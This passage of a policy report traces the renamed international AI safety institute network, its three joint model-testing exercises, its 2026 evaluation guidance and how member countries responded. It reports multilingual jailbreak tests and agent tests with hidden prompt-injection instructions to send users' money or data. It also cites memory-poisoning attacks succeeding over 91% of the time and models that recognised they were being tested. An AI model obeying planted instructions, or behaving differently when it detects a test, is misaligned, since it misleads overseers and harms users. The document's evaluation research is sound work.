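Rachovitsa wrote before the San Diego decision, and the failed July proposal was her strongest evidence that other members would resist. The members' later agreement weakens her hope that other countries would fill the gap and supports her warning that British and American priorities were entering the network.

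Others took the change at face value. CADE, a digital policy project, described the new name and mandate in *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* as a sign of the growing importance of science-based assessment. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* closely followed the British government's explanation. The news service MLex, however, pointed out the removal of "safety" in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), although officials had not commented on it.

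A third explanation is that the members chose neutral words to keep the United States in the network. The best evidence is a February 2026 statement in which NIST justified CAISI's membership by citing Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. NIST said that CAISI took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement in the network. An American official could defend attending a measurement network in those terms more easily than a safety network, because the administration had removed the word "safety" from its own institute's name.

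This explanation has two problems. First, the United States sent a representative to Vancouver a month after renaming its own institute, while the network still had "safety" in its name, and no account of either meeting reports an American threat to leave. Second, MLex credited Britain with leading the calls for change, which suggests that Britain wanted a new label for its own reasons. The need to keep the United States in the network may have helped persuade the other members, but they may just have been tired of arguing about a word with the two members that had the most experience testing advanced models.

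If the neutral name was meant to keep the Americans involved, it worked only in part. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and contributed to the guidance that followed, and the new name may have made that easier. But there is no sign that it brought the Americans back to joint testing, the network's most demanding shared activity. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of every member's role in the three joint tests, lists the United States as absent from the third and finds no published joint test after it. Rachovitsa says that the Americans missed the second as well.

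The compromise explanation still accounts best for the words the members chose, since "measurement" was acceptable in Washington and did not require anyone else to rename an institute. But the critics are right that the members gave up their one public statement of what the testing was for, and the British government then presented its purpose as trust and adoption. The members' 2024 promises were already so loose that any government could do as little as it liked. Even so, a member that lost interest in dangerous capabilities would then have had to explain why it belonged to a safety network, which it no longer has to do.

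## The network's joint tests and guidance before and after the renamings

The network's members ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, all before the network changed its name. From the first exercise, they focused more on how to test models than on the scores, so "measurement" and "evaluation" in the new name describe their early work fairly well. They added cyberattacks to the topics they tested in February 2025, days before Britain renamed its institute. A larger change came in 2026, when they published a statement of shared principles and a guide for outside evaluators, which gave general advice on testing and left safeguards, AI agents and how to interpret results for later.

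### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in the weeks before the San Francisco launch. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how their staff met weekly to test a single model, Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta had made available for download. They used three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers:

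- GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.
- SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with some questions that the text does not answer, which shows whether a model invents a reply.
- MMMLU, a test of general knowledge in fourteen languages.

None of these benchmarks measures a dangerous ability. The members accepted that GSM8K and SQuAD were probably saturated, meaning leading models score too high for the results to distinguish them. They used the benchmarks anyway because they wanted to learn how to test together and were not aiming for "novel or safety-oriented results".

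The maths test shows how institutes can get different results from the same model. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all gave Llama eight solved problems as examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples. The American institute reported that the model solved 96.4% of the problems, the British institute 94.8% and the Singaporean institute 89.9%.

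To mark one answer, the testing software sends the model a problem, receives several lines of working, picks out the final number and compares it with the correct one. Two settings can cause the software to mark a correct solution wrong. The token limit caps the length of the reply (a token is a word or part of a word), so a long solution may be cut off before it reaches the answer. The parsing rule determines where the software looks for the answer, and it may miss a correct number in an unexpected format.

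The three institutes shared their code and logs, read the model's replies together and traced the gap to these two settings. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, almost the same as the American one. All three had tested the same model, so the 6.3-point difference came entirely from the test. If a government had set a pass mark of 90%, the model would have failed in Singapore and passed in Washington before the correction. The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, which is more than the two institutes' stated margins of error, and the members did not explain this remaining gap.

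On the reading test, the institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The Americans spent extra time writing detailed instructions and asked the model to reason in steps, while the British and Singaporeans gave it basic instructions. The Americans obtained an F1 score of 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. F1 combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it contains. The difference in prompting did not need correcting, because the approaches suit different purposes. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do will prefer the American approach, and one who wants to know what an ordinary user would get may prefer the British. The members reported the range of results instead of choosing one.

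Only the Americans ran the language test. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the Americans had supplied worked examples in English for every language, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that native speakers would make such tests fairer, and the next exercise relied on them.

### Safeguards in ten languages, February 2025

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise and published a summary on 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the exercise's language tests, which the members first released in June 2025. The tests covered two open models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Google's Gemma 2, using 699 prompts about five kinds of harm: privacy breaches, violent crime, non-violent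 crime, intellectual property violations and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

The members translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, though only partly for some languages, and produced more than 6,000 new prompts. A third AI model then judged whether each reply was acceptable. Human reviewers who knew the language also judged each reply, and their judgment overrode the model's when the two disagreed.

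The reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of the replies from one model and 73.7% from the other. The members named the two models but did not say which score belonged to which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, reviewers accepted only about half of the replies to jailbreaking attempts from at least one model. On privacy, however, English scored 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other.

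The AI judge was not reliable enough to replace human reviewers. It disagreed with them on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages, including 15% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. In the most common disagreement, it accepted replies that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. For example, one user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but explained what the test required. The AI judge accepted the reply because of the warning, while the human reviewer rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the user.

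Local knowledge helped with the law as well as the language. Canada's institute, which reviewed the Cantonese replies, found that some prompts meant to test misuse did not work under Canadian law. One concerned copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016. This is the best evidence that the network's aim of inclusion improved its tests. Companies also had some use for the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, links to the members' report in its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

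Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. They ran each language once, tested only two models, had few reviewers for most languages and could not adapt every translation to the local culture. Small differences between languages therefore mean little. The AI judge's mistakes are better established, because the reviewers examined individual replies and found the same pattern in several languages.

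Britain led a separate set of cybersecurity tests on Mistral Large. These used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and about 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The members published lessons about method from this part, but no scores. Agreeing on prompts and software in advance saved them much of the time they had lost comparing results in November.

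Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives the members' reasons for this work, referring to "public safety and national security domains" that include cybersecurity and chemical and biological capabilities. Four days later Peter Kyle used much the same list to justify the new name of Britain's institute. The network was therefore already working on security, and describing its work in those terms, before any member changed its name.

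### AI agents, July 2025

The third exercise, from April to July 2025, was the first after Britain renamed its institute. The network's members tested agents, which can take harmful actions as well as give harmful answers. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and another on cybersecurity, led by Britain. The members published the results to accompany their Vancouver meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

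For leaks and fraud, the members gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. They kept seven of the languages from February besides English and added Hindi in place of Cantonese and Malay. The agents worked with simulated tools, so they could not harm anyone. The tasks covered three situations:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger.
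- The user makes a harmless request that is unclear or hides a risk, such as posting a list of messages when one of them contains a password.

The larger, closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open model passed 23%. Even the best results for particular risks were around 60 to 70%, compared with about 99% in February. Seah and colleagues warn against comparing these results directly because the models and tasks differed. The pass rate reflects incompetence as well as danger, since agents that could not use their tools failed some of the harmless tasks. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often such agents would do harm.

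Some agents also recognized that they were being tested. When a tester asked for a false identity and an application for an American Social Security number, one model complied but advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in English. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in real use.

The members used two AI judges this time. The judges disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of tasks, usually by being too lenient. Both treated a request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. The human reviewers also sometimes disagreed with each other, for instance on whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. The members had not settled such questions before they started and recommended doing so next time.

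They also recorded practical limits. They ran each combination of model and language once, and a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks. Translation also caused errors, because a name might change in the task but not in the tool the agent had to use.

In the cybersecurity part, Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia gave two open models the 40 Cybench exercises and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. They changed one setting at a time to see which affected the results, and the choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard prompt, the models solved about 57% and 68% of the Intercode tasks but only 8% and 11% of the Cybench ones. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes, and running more than about five attempts per task made the results little more certain.

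Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's replies more random, hurt the performance of one of the two anonymous models. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, but UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the summary for general readers, identifies it as Model F. The labels were apparently swapped.

Faults in the test caused some of the failures. Logs showed signs of a broken test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One Intercode task told the agents to open encrypt.txt when the file was actually named encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A stronger model might have worked around such problems, so the scores probably understate what the agents could do. UK AISI also lists the small number of models, limited statistical power and lack of time as weaknesses.

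The members said the exercise was not meant to rank models. They called it a test of "agentic safety" five months after Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name, and they kept the phrase in the 2026 edition, which has the network's new name on its first page.

### Participants and subjects

The table lists the two 2025 exercises by part, because the American role differed between them.

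| Exercise | Subject | Leading members | Other participants | Role of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Maths, reading and general knowledge | United States, Britain, Singapore | Other members gave input | Co-led the exercise and ran tests |
| February 2025, languages | Safeguards in ten languages | Singapore, Japan | Australia, Britain, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | None recorded |
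| February 2025, cybersecurity | Hacking tasks in English, Japanese and Korean | Britain | Australia, EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | "Input and analysis" |
| July 2025, leaks and fraud | Agents in nine languages | Singapore | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea | None recorded |
| July 2025, cybersecurity | Agents on hacking tasks | Britain | Australia, Canada, EU, Kenya, South Korea | None recorded, but the testers used CAISI's software |

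Accounts of the February exercise disagree about the United States' involvement. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names the nine other members but not the United States, as do Vij and colleagues. But the network's two papers from the time of the Paris summit credit the United States with "input and analysis" on the cybersecurity tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) has the fuller list of contributors.

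These accounts fit together if the Americans helped analyse the cybersecurity results but took no part in the language tests, which are the only subject of the June report. The February 2025 papers are also closer to the event than the Australian page, which the department updated in June 2026 and which uses the network's new name for an exercise held before the renaming. Rachovitsa's claim that the Americans missed the second exercise is therefore close to the truth but too strong.

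No list of participants in the July 2025 joint test includes the Americans, including the one in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Japan AISI referred to ten countries, but probably meant the whole network, since Seah and colleagues name only nine participants. The testers used a version of Cybench that CAISI had published, so they could get it without any American taking part.

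The exercise began in April, about two months before Lutnick renamed the American institute, so the new name is unlikely to explain the American absence. The change of administration in January is a more likely reason, because the White House had already kept the institute's staff away from Paris in February. The other nine members took part in both 2025 exercises, so only the United States was missing, though its companies make most of the leading models.

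The subjects tested changed less than the participants did. From February to July the members dropped violent crime and intellectual property, kept cybersecurity, and replaced non-violent crime and privacy with the closely related subjects of fraud and leaks. This is a small move towards security, which may be partly due to the tests available for agents. The members had not tested for bias in either of the first two exercises, so the British and American objections to that subject did not remove anything from the joint work.

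None of the three exercises covered chemical or biological weapons, the most sensitive part of the British and American mandates. The members used mostly open models and public benchmarks, which all ten could share. Britain and the United States tested for the most serious dangers on their own or with each other, before and after they renamed their institutes.

### The research agenda on AI-generated content

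At the launch in November 2024, the members also published a joint research agenda on synthetic content. NIST's launch fact sheet lists the agenda's three priorities: how well existing methods of identifying AI-generated content resist attack, what new methods might work, and how to stop models from producing harmful material such as child sexual abuse images.

Governments and foundations promised money for this research. South Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years, Australia about $1.4 million a year, and the United States $3.8 million through USAID, its foreign aid agency, for a wider programme that included the research. The Knight Foundation promised $3 million, the industry-backed AI Safety Fund $1 million and the Omidyar Network $250,000. NIST's total of "more than $11 million" counts only the first year of the South Korean money. The American share depended most on politics,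 and the Trump administration closed USAID in 2025.

Synthetic content was still on the agenda in Vancouver, but the members' 2026 statement and guidance did not cover it. A turn to security would not explain the omission, because Britain's institute included AI-generated child abuse images in its work on crime. The subject fits less well with a focus on measurement, because two of the research agenda's three priorities concern ways to label or detect content and the third concerns safeguards. The research was mostly about reducing harm and only partly about assessing models.

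### The consensus statement of February 2026

In February 2026 the members published what they had agreed in San Diego. According to the UK AI Security Institute, they reached consensus on eight points:

- Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test.
- They should choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use.
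- They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading the model's replies.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
- They should make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
- They should give estimates of uncertainty and make test conditions realistic.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

Several of these points come from the joint tests. The institutes had disagreed about best and ordinary performance in the 2024 reading test. They had also found Singapore's error by reading replies together. The last point repeats the main lesson of February 2025, that a safeguard may work in English and fail in other languages. The members therefore carried their earlier work on method into the renamed network.

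The eight points are hard to object to, but the members left harder questions open, including whether a test needs a theory of harm, what evaluators should do first when money is short, how flexible report templates should be, how to test a whole AI product instead of the model inside it, and how much to publish when the method itself could help someone misuse a model. NIST announced the statement under a narrower title than the British did, describing it as practices for "automated evaluations", which became the subject of the network's first guide.

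### The guidance of July 2026

The members completed the guide for their Seoul meeting in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It covers tests that software marks without a person checking each answer. The members advise evaluators to take these steps:

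1. State why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure.
2. Survey existing benchmarks, inspect some of the questions, and reject those that are saturated or that the model may have seen in training.
3. Write down how they will prompt the model and mark its answers, always using the same marking rules for every model they compare.
4. Adjust prompts and settings until the model performs at the level they want to measure, and record every change.
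5. Start with small runs, keep full logs, and check any AI judge against human judgements on a sample.
6. Read the model's replies to look for faults, cheating and signs that the model knows it is in a test.

The fourth step carries the greatest risk of error. An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts to suit the questions in the final test will get a score that is too high. The members therefore recommend splitting the questions into three sets. With 200 questions, for example, an evaluator might explore with four, adjust the prompts on 150 and keep the other 46 unseen for the final result. The members describe these proportions as only a rule of thumb and say the number of questions in each set matters more.

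The guide's advice also applies to the disagreements of 2024. The members advise comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps, which could have exposed Singapore's maths error at once. They require the same marking rules for every model but let evaluators vary the prompts to suit their purpose. Under that advice, neither the American nor the British approach to the reading test was wrong, provided each institute explained its choice.

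The members left a good deal out. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists the exclusions, among them:

- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- tests of agents
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do
- studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task
- the interpretation of results

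The members had spent both 2025 exercises on safeguards and agents. The exclusion of test interpretation matters most for the network's mission, because in 2024 the members had said they wanted a common approach to it. They said they chose automated tests because new evaluators would probably run those first, and that they might return to the other subjects. That is a sensible order for a first guide, so the omissions do not show that the members have given up on those subjects.

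Security is not the guide's main theme either. The members give the risk of cyber misuse as one possible reason for a test, but they also mention customer service and the screening of job applicants. They say good evaluation supports the "trusted adoption" of AI, and they use the word "safety" only in names and titles. The testing methods continue the 2024 work, while the purpose matches the British government's December 2025 announcement. The guide also has a footnote on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires tests to be valid and reproducible. The American center thus shares a guide that refers evaluators to European rules, although Lutnick told the center to guard against foreign regulation.

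Three members published articles on the questions left open in February. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing the products people use. Canada's institute favours openness in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, but the AI Security Institute notes that it would withhold sensitive data on weapons and cyberattacks, and details of successful jailbreaks. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to ask first which decision the test will inform, and to start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

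### Plans after the Seoul meeting

The AI Security Institute said that members would next agree on further best practices, particularly on what agents can do. Agents were also the subject of the network's July 2025 exercise, and by the time of the announcement they had begun causing real incidents. The institute announced no date and no fourth joint test.

The members completed three joint testing exercises in about nine months. The tests then apparently stopped, five months before the members renamed the network.

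## How the other eight members responded

None of the other eight members appears to have dropped "safety" from its institute's name after Britain and the United States did. Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea kept the word, and Australia chose it in November 2025 for an institute that opened the next year. France and the European Union had already picked other names, and it is unclear whether Kenya has an institute. Canada, South Korea and Australia also promised their institutes new funding after the renamings.

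The members' shared research lost funding in 2025 when the Trump administration closed the agency that had made the largest annual pledge. The closure was a foreign aid decision, unrelated to the American institute's new name.

### Four institutes that kept "safety"

**Canada.** The government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. (It is abbreviated CAISI, as the American center has been since June 2025.) Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for ministers, describes how it works. An office in the industry department handles policy and foreign relations, and two outside bodies run the research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research gives grants to academics, and the National Research Council had started 13 projects that the government chose. Some of the grants cover bias,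 which Britain had excluded from its institute's remit. In November 2025, for example, the Canadians launched a project on dialect bias in AI models for linguistic minorities.

In July 2025, five months after the British renaming, the Government of Canada (2025) also announced C$1 million from the Canadian institute for the Alignment Project, the British institute's research fund. In June 2026 the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promised to expand the Canadian institute's capacity for "transparent evaluations of AI models". BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* put the commitment at C$50 million, though it is unclear whether this is in addition to the original sum.

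**Japan.** The Japan AI Safety Institute dates from early 2024 and belongs to the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency. CFG could not establish the institute's budget. At the Vancouver meeting in July 2025, the institute promoted the Hiroshima AI Process, international guidelines for AI developers that the G7 began under Japan's presidency. Japan AISI's *Future Developments of HAIP* describes a side event, held with Canadian help, on the part of the process that invites companies to report how they manage risks. Twenty organisations had published reports on the OECD's website since February. Participants wanted clearer instructions on what to report and did not want the companies ranked. Officials also explained how Japan would align the guidelines under its new AI law with the Hiroshima principles. Japan hoped that the other institutes would adopt all this as best practice,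 which is close to what the members had meant by "guidance" in 2024.

**Singapore.** Singapore made an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, its AI safety institute. The centre started in 2022 with a S$50 million grant, and CFG did not know how much of it was left by 2024. Singapore has led or co-led part of all three joint tests, more than any other of the eight members. CFG said in 2024 that the centre had to balance safety with promoting innovation and the adoption of AI, so the British government's December 2025 account of the network, which tied trust to adoption, would have been familiar in Singapore. That may have made the new name easier to accept after Singapore's objections in July.

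**South Korea.** The AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 as the hub of a consortium of 24 companies and institutions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. In October 2025 its director, Kim Myuhng-joo, told Yoo that he would use sharply increased funding in 2026 to expand testing and to work with groups such as Scale AI, an American data and evaluation company. A year later a member of parliament cited the institute's tests of three kinds of attack on AI: inserting malicious instructions, tampering with stored information, and planting biased material in a system's memory. Most of the defences failed, and the memory attacks succeeded more than 91% of the time, according to 이 (2026), in *배경훈, 아모데이 AI 위험 경고에 "이율배반적"*, a report by the Korean news agency Newspim.

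South Korea also worked on security with the United States outside the network. The US State Department held a four-day exchange on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats at the Korea AI Safety Institute in January 2026, after a workshop in California the previous August. About 30 of the institute's researchers and 11 Americans, some from CAISI, took part, according to the institute's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026). The network's joint tests have never covered such weapons. Like Britain, South Korea kept its most sensitive work for a bilateral partner, although it had not changed its institute's name.

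### Australia's new institute

Australia joined the network in 2024 without an institute. In November 2025, after Britain and the United States had renamed theirs and shortly before the San Diego meeting, it announced an AI Safety Institute. The Australian Government said the institute would work with the network and other partners. According to a government transcript, the industry minister, Tim Ayres, told reporters that Australia had agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to create the institute. Because Australia was keeping an earlier commitment, the name is weak evidence of what ministers thought of the British and American changes, though it does show that those changes did not deter them from using the word "safety".

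Pulse+IT's *New AI safety institute to launch* (2025) reported that Australia's institute has A$29.9 million. An opinion article, Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, says that the money is spread over four years and that Britain's institute gets 16 times as much. It argues that funding brings access, since the British institute could test Anthropic's Mythos model for risks and the Australian one could not. Funding probably matters, because companies have reason to prefer a tester with experienced staff. But the British institute also had a head start of more than two years, so the comparison does not show how much access a bigger budget would have given Australia.

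Australia's AI Safety Institute aims to test new models and applications, help regulators respond to harm, and shape AI development and governance in Australia's interests. It also plans to monitor how AI affects families, communities and businesses. It has "safety" in its name but also does security work, and its technical partners include the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency. It treats measurement as part of safety. Its definition of AI safety science covers reliable ways of measuring how AI systems behave and what effects they have, as well as ways to understand and influence both.

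Australia's case for its institute also resembles the British case for the renamed network. Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption* describes trust as central to Australia's AI strategy. A government can evidently justify testing as a way to promote AI adoption and still call the testing body a safety institute.

### France, the European Union and Kenya

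**France.** France announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) at the end of January 2025, two weeks before the British renaming, so it did not copy the word "security" from Britain. The French word *sécurité* can also mean "safety", so the English translation looks closer to the British name than the original does. France was already using the word "evaluation" in 2024, when CFG listed its contribution as an AI evaluation centre run by Inria, a computer science institute, and LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing. CFG found no clear budget. In 2026 INESIA wrote the network's article on testing with limited resources.

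**The European Union.** The EU AI Office started with €46.5 million from the European Commission's existing budgets. Its main job is to enforce the AI Act, so its duties and expected funding depend on European law, and another member's change of name could not affect them. The Commission made it the EU's safety institute only after the network was announced. In 2024, CFG complained that the office had not hired a chief scientist or a head for its AI safety unit more than three months after its launch. The office has contributed to joint tests but has not led one.

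**Kenya.** Kenya had not said in 2024 whether it would create an institute, and it is unclear which body represents it now. The founding members described themselves as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", which allowed for members without an institute. Canadian and British officials continued to list Kenya as a member after the renamings.

### Attendance and work

All ten members attended the San Francisco meeting in November 2024, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted nine at the Vancouver meeting in July 2025, with Kenya absent. No comparable lists are public for the later meetings. The UK government named the ten members in its announcement after the San Diego meeting, and the AI Security Institute did the same after Seoul, but both were describing the network's membership, not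 attendance.

The table also includes joint testing and article writing as signs of commitment, since both take more effort than sending a delegate. The joint tests of February and July 2025 had two parts each, so a member could join up to four. Three members wrote articles that accompanied the Seoul meeting in July 2026.

| Member | San Francisco, 2024 | Vancouver, 2025 | Parts of the 2025 joint tests | Article for Seoul, 2026 |
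|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | 3 of 4 | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | 3 of 4 | No |
| France | Yes | Yes | 3 of 4 | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | 3 of 4 | No |
| Kenya | Yes | No | 3 of 4 | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | 3 of 4 | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 | No |

By this measure Kenya was about as active as France or Japan, despite missing the Vancouver meeting. It had contributed to the test whose results the members published there. The reason for its absence is unclear, and one missed meeting is weak evidence that it was losing interest.

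The counts do not reflect differences in effort. Singapore led two of the three activities it took part in, while Australia brought in researchers from its national science agency, CSIRO, and three outside organisations for the July test. South Korea has no article in the last column, but its institute scheduled its second international conference in Seoul for the month of the network's meeting. The conference's title includes both disputed words, "safety" and "security", and Luma's *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security* (2026) lists Microsoft, Google and the Future of Life Institute among the partners.

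Most of this evidence predates December 2025, when the network changed its name. The members have not published a joint test since, so there is no good way to tell whether the eight would still put in as much work as they did in 2025. The Seoul articles and the shared guide show that at least some of them still contribute, though writing an article takes much less work than running thousands of prompts in nine languages.

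### What officials said about staying

Kim spoke more openly about the disagreements than any other official from the eight members. He told Yoo in July 2025 about the Vancouver agreement to keep working together, and in October he said that cooperation remained strong despite the changes in American policy.

Kim had an interest in making the network look healthy, since his institute was one of its keenest members. But in the July interview he also disclosed that the members had quarrelled over the name, which he probably would not have done if he wanted only to reassure people. The third joint test, published that month, also supports his account. However, he was describing the members' intentions, and the Vancouver agreement did not oblige them to do anything specific.

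Canadian officials were more diplomatic in their briefing for ministers. They acknowledged that the Paris summit had placed "greater emphasis on supporting adoption and innovation", but said that Canada and its closest allies still recognised the importance of building trust in AI. They also expected the network to contribute to "internationally recognized AI safety standards" that could support policy in many countries. That expectation goes further than the 2024 mission statement and is hard to reconcile with Howard Lutnick's aim of American dominance in such standards.

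By December 2026, Canadian ministers were looking beyond the network. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said on 3 December that a global AI safety board had become "more urgent", according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). He and Prime Minister Mark Carney want to model it on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Solomon would not say whether the board would definitely be created. The proposal may mean that Canada doubts the network can do this job, but it is not a sign that Canada is leaving. The network compares testing methods, while the board would monitor risks worldwide and advise governments on them.

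### The $11 million for research on AI-generated content

At the San Francisco launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced "more than $11 million" for research on synthetic content, including $3.8 million promised by USAID, the American aid agency. SIIA, an American software industry association, described the USAID money as support for AI safety initiatives "in partner countries abroad" (SIIA, 2024). This made the USAID pledge the closest to the network's aim of including poorer countries.

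The Trump administration began dismantling USAID within weeks of taking office, and it is unclear whether the agency had paid out any of the $3.8 million before then. The closure began months before Lutnick renamed the American institute and affected aid programmes of every kind, so the money would have been at the same risk if the institute had kept its name.

The other pledges did not depend on Washington. South Korea's four-year pledge was the largest in total. Kim had said in November 2024 that his government had already budgeted for countermeasures against deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in 2025, so part of the pledge may have been money that South Korea meant to spend anyway. It is also unclear how much South Korea, Australia's CSIRO and the private donors have spent since then, because the network's later announcements do not mention the total.

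Research on the risks of AI-generated content continued. Australia and Canada led the drafting of a full research agenda, which the members published in July 2025. In November 2025 Canada, which had pledged nothing in San Francisco, backed a project on synthetic content in its justice system, and Canada's National Research Council was working on deepfake detection. The network's 2026 guidance does not cover the subject, so the work seems to have passed to individual countries with their own budgets.

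### Renamings and domestic causes

The British and American renamings affected how the eight describe the network. Australia's institute, for example, uses the network's new name and describes its work as "strengthening the science that underpins AI evaluation". On the same web page, it still explains that joint tests help manage risks before AI systems harm Australians, a reason the British government left out of its December 2025 announcement.

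Changes inside the eight countries usually have more immediate explanations than the rebrandings. South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, before any member had renamed an institute. The law took effect in January 2026 and, according to the OECD, provides for an AI safety institute as part of a national framework. That probably makes the institute's name and purpose harder to change than the American center's, which a Commerce secretary could rewrite in a press release.

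South Korea also changed government, with Lee Jae-myung becoming president in June 2025 after the removal of Yoon Suk Yeol. Under Lee, AI moved to the centre of science policy, according to Japan Science and Technology Agency's *韓国李政権の科学技術政策* (2026). The government tripled its AI budget to 9.9 trillion won ($7.4 billion) in 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth* found that only two of the government's 533 AI projects directly addressed possible harms, and that they received about 0.01% of the money. A ministry official said the budget proposed for the following year included more such projects if those on AI safety and reliability were counted. The 2026 figure may likewise leave out the institute's own work. Even so, the Korean government had shifted its priorities towards growth, much as Washington had, but without renaming its institute.

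The same government's interest in cybersecurity comes more from American trade policy than from the renamings. In July 2026, after Washington suddenly restricted exports of advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon promised a Korean cybersecurity model by the end of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch sovereign AI for cybersecurity this year* (2026). He also wanted the country to consider building a model as capable as Mythos in the long run. In October he dismissed a warning about AI from Anthropic's chief executive as contradictory, but he agreed that people need a "kill switch" for AI systems and thought South Korea was well placed to host international talks on controlling them.

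Similarly, Canada's government created an AI ministry in May 2025 and planned to prioritise AI's economic potential as host of that year's G7 summit, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. It had not said whether it would bring back an earlier bill to regulate AI. These choices followed a change of prime minister, and the institute kept its name and its grants. In December 2026, Solomon gave the institute another C$2 million for research on defending against AI-enabled attacks, days after the government disclosed an apparent attack of that kind on its own systems that had affected at least 4,600 people and organisations.

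## The 2026 dispute over British access to American models

In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American AI companies to keep their newest models from Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1. According to the Telegraph, the administration dropped the request within weeks, and Britain's AI minister announced on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest models.

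The dispute grew out of controls that Washington began introducing in spring 2026, more than out of the American institute's new name and duties of 2025. Britain, now the Network Coordinator, learned that another member's government could cut off its access to the most advanced models. The United States broke no promise to the network, because the members had never agreed to let one another test models.

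### American controls before September

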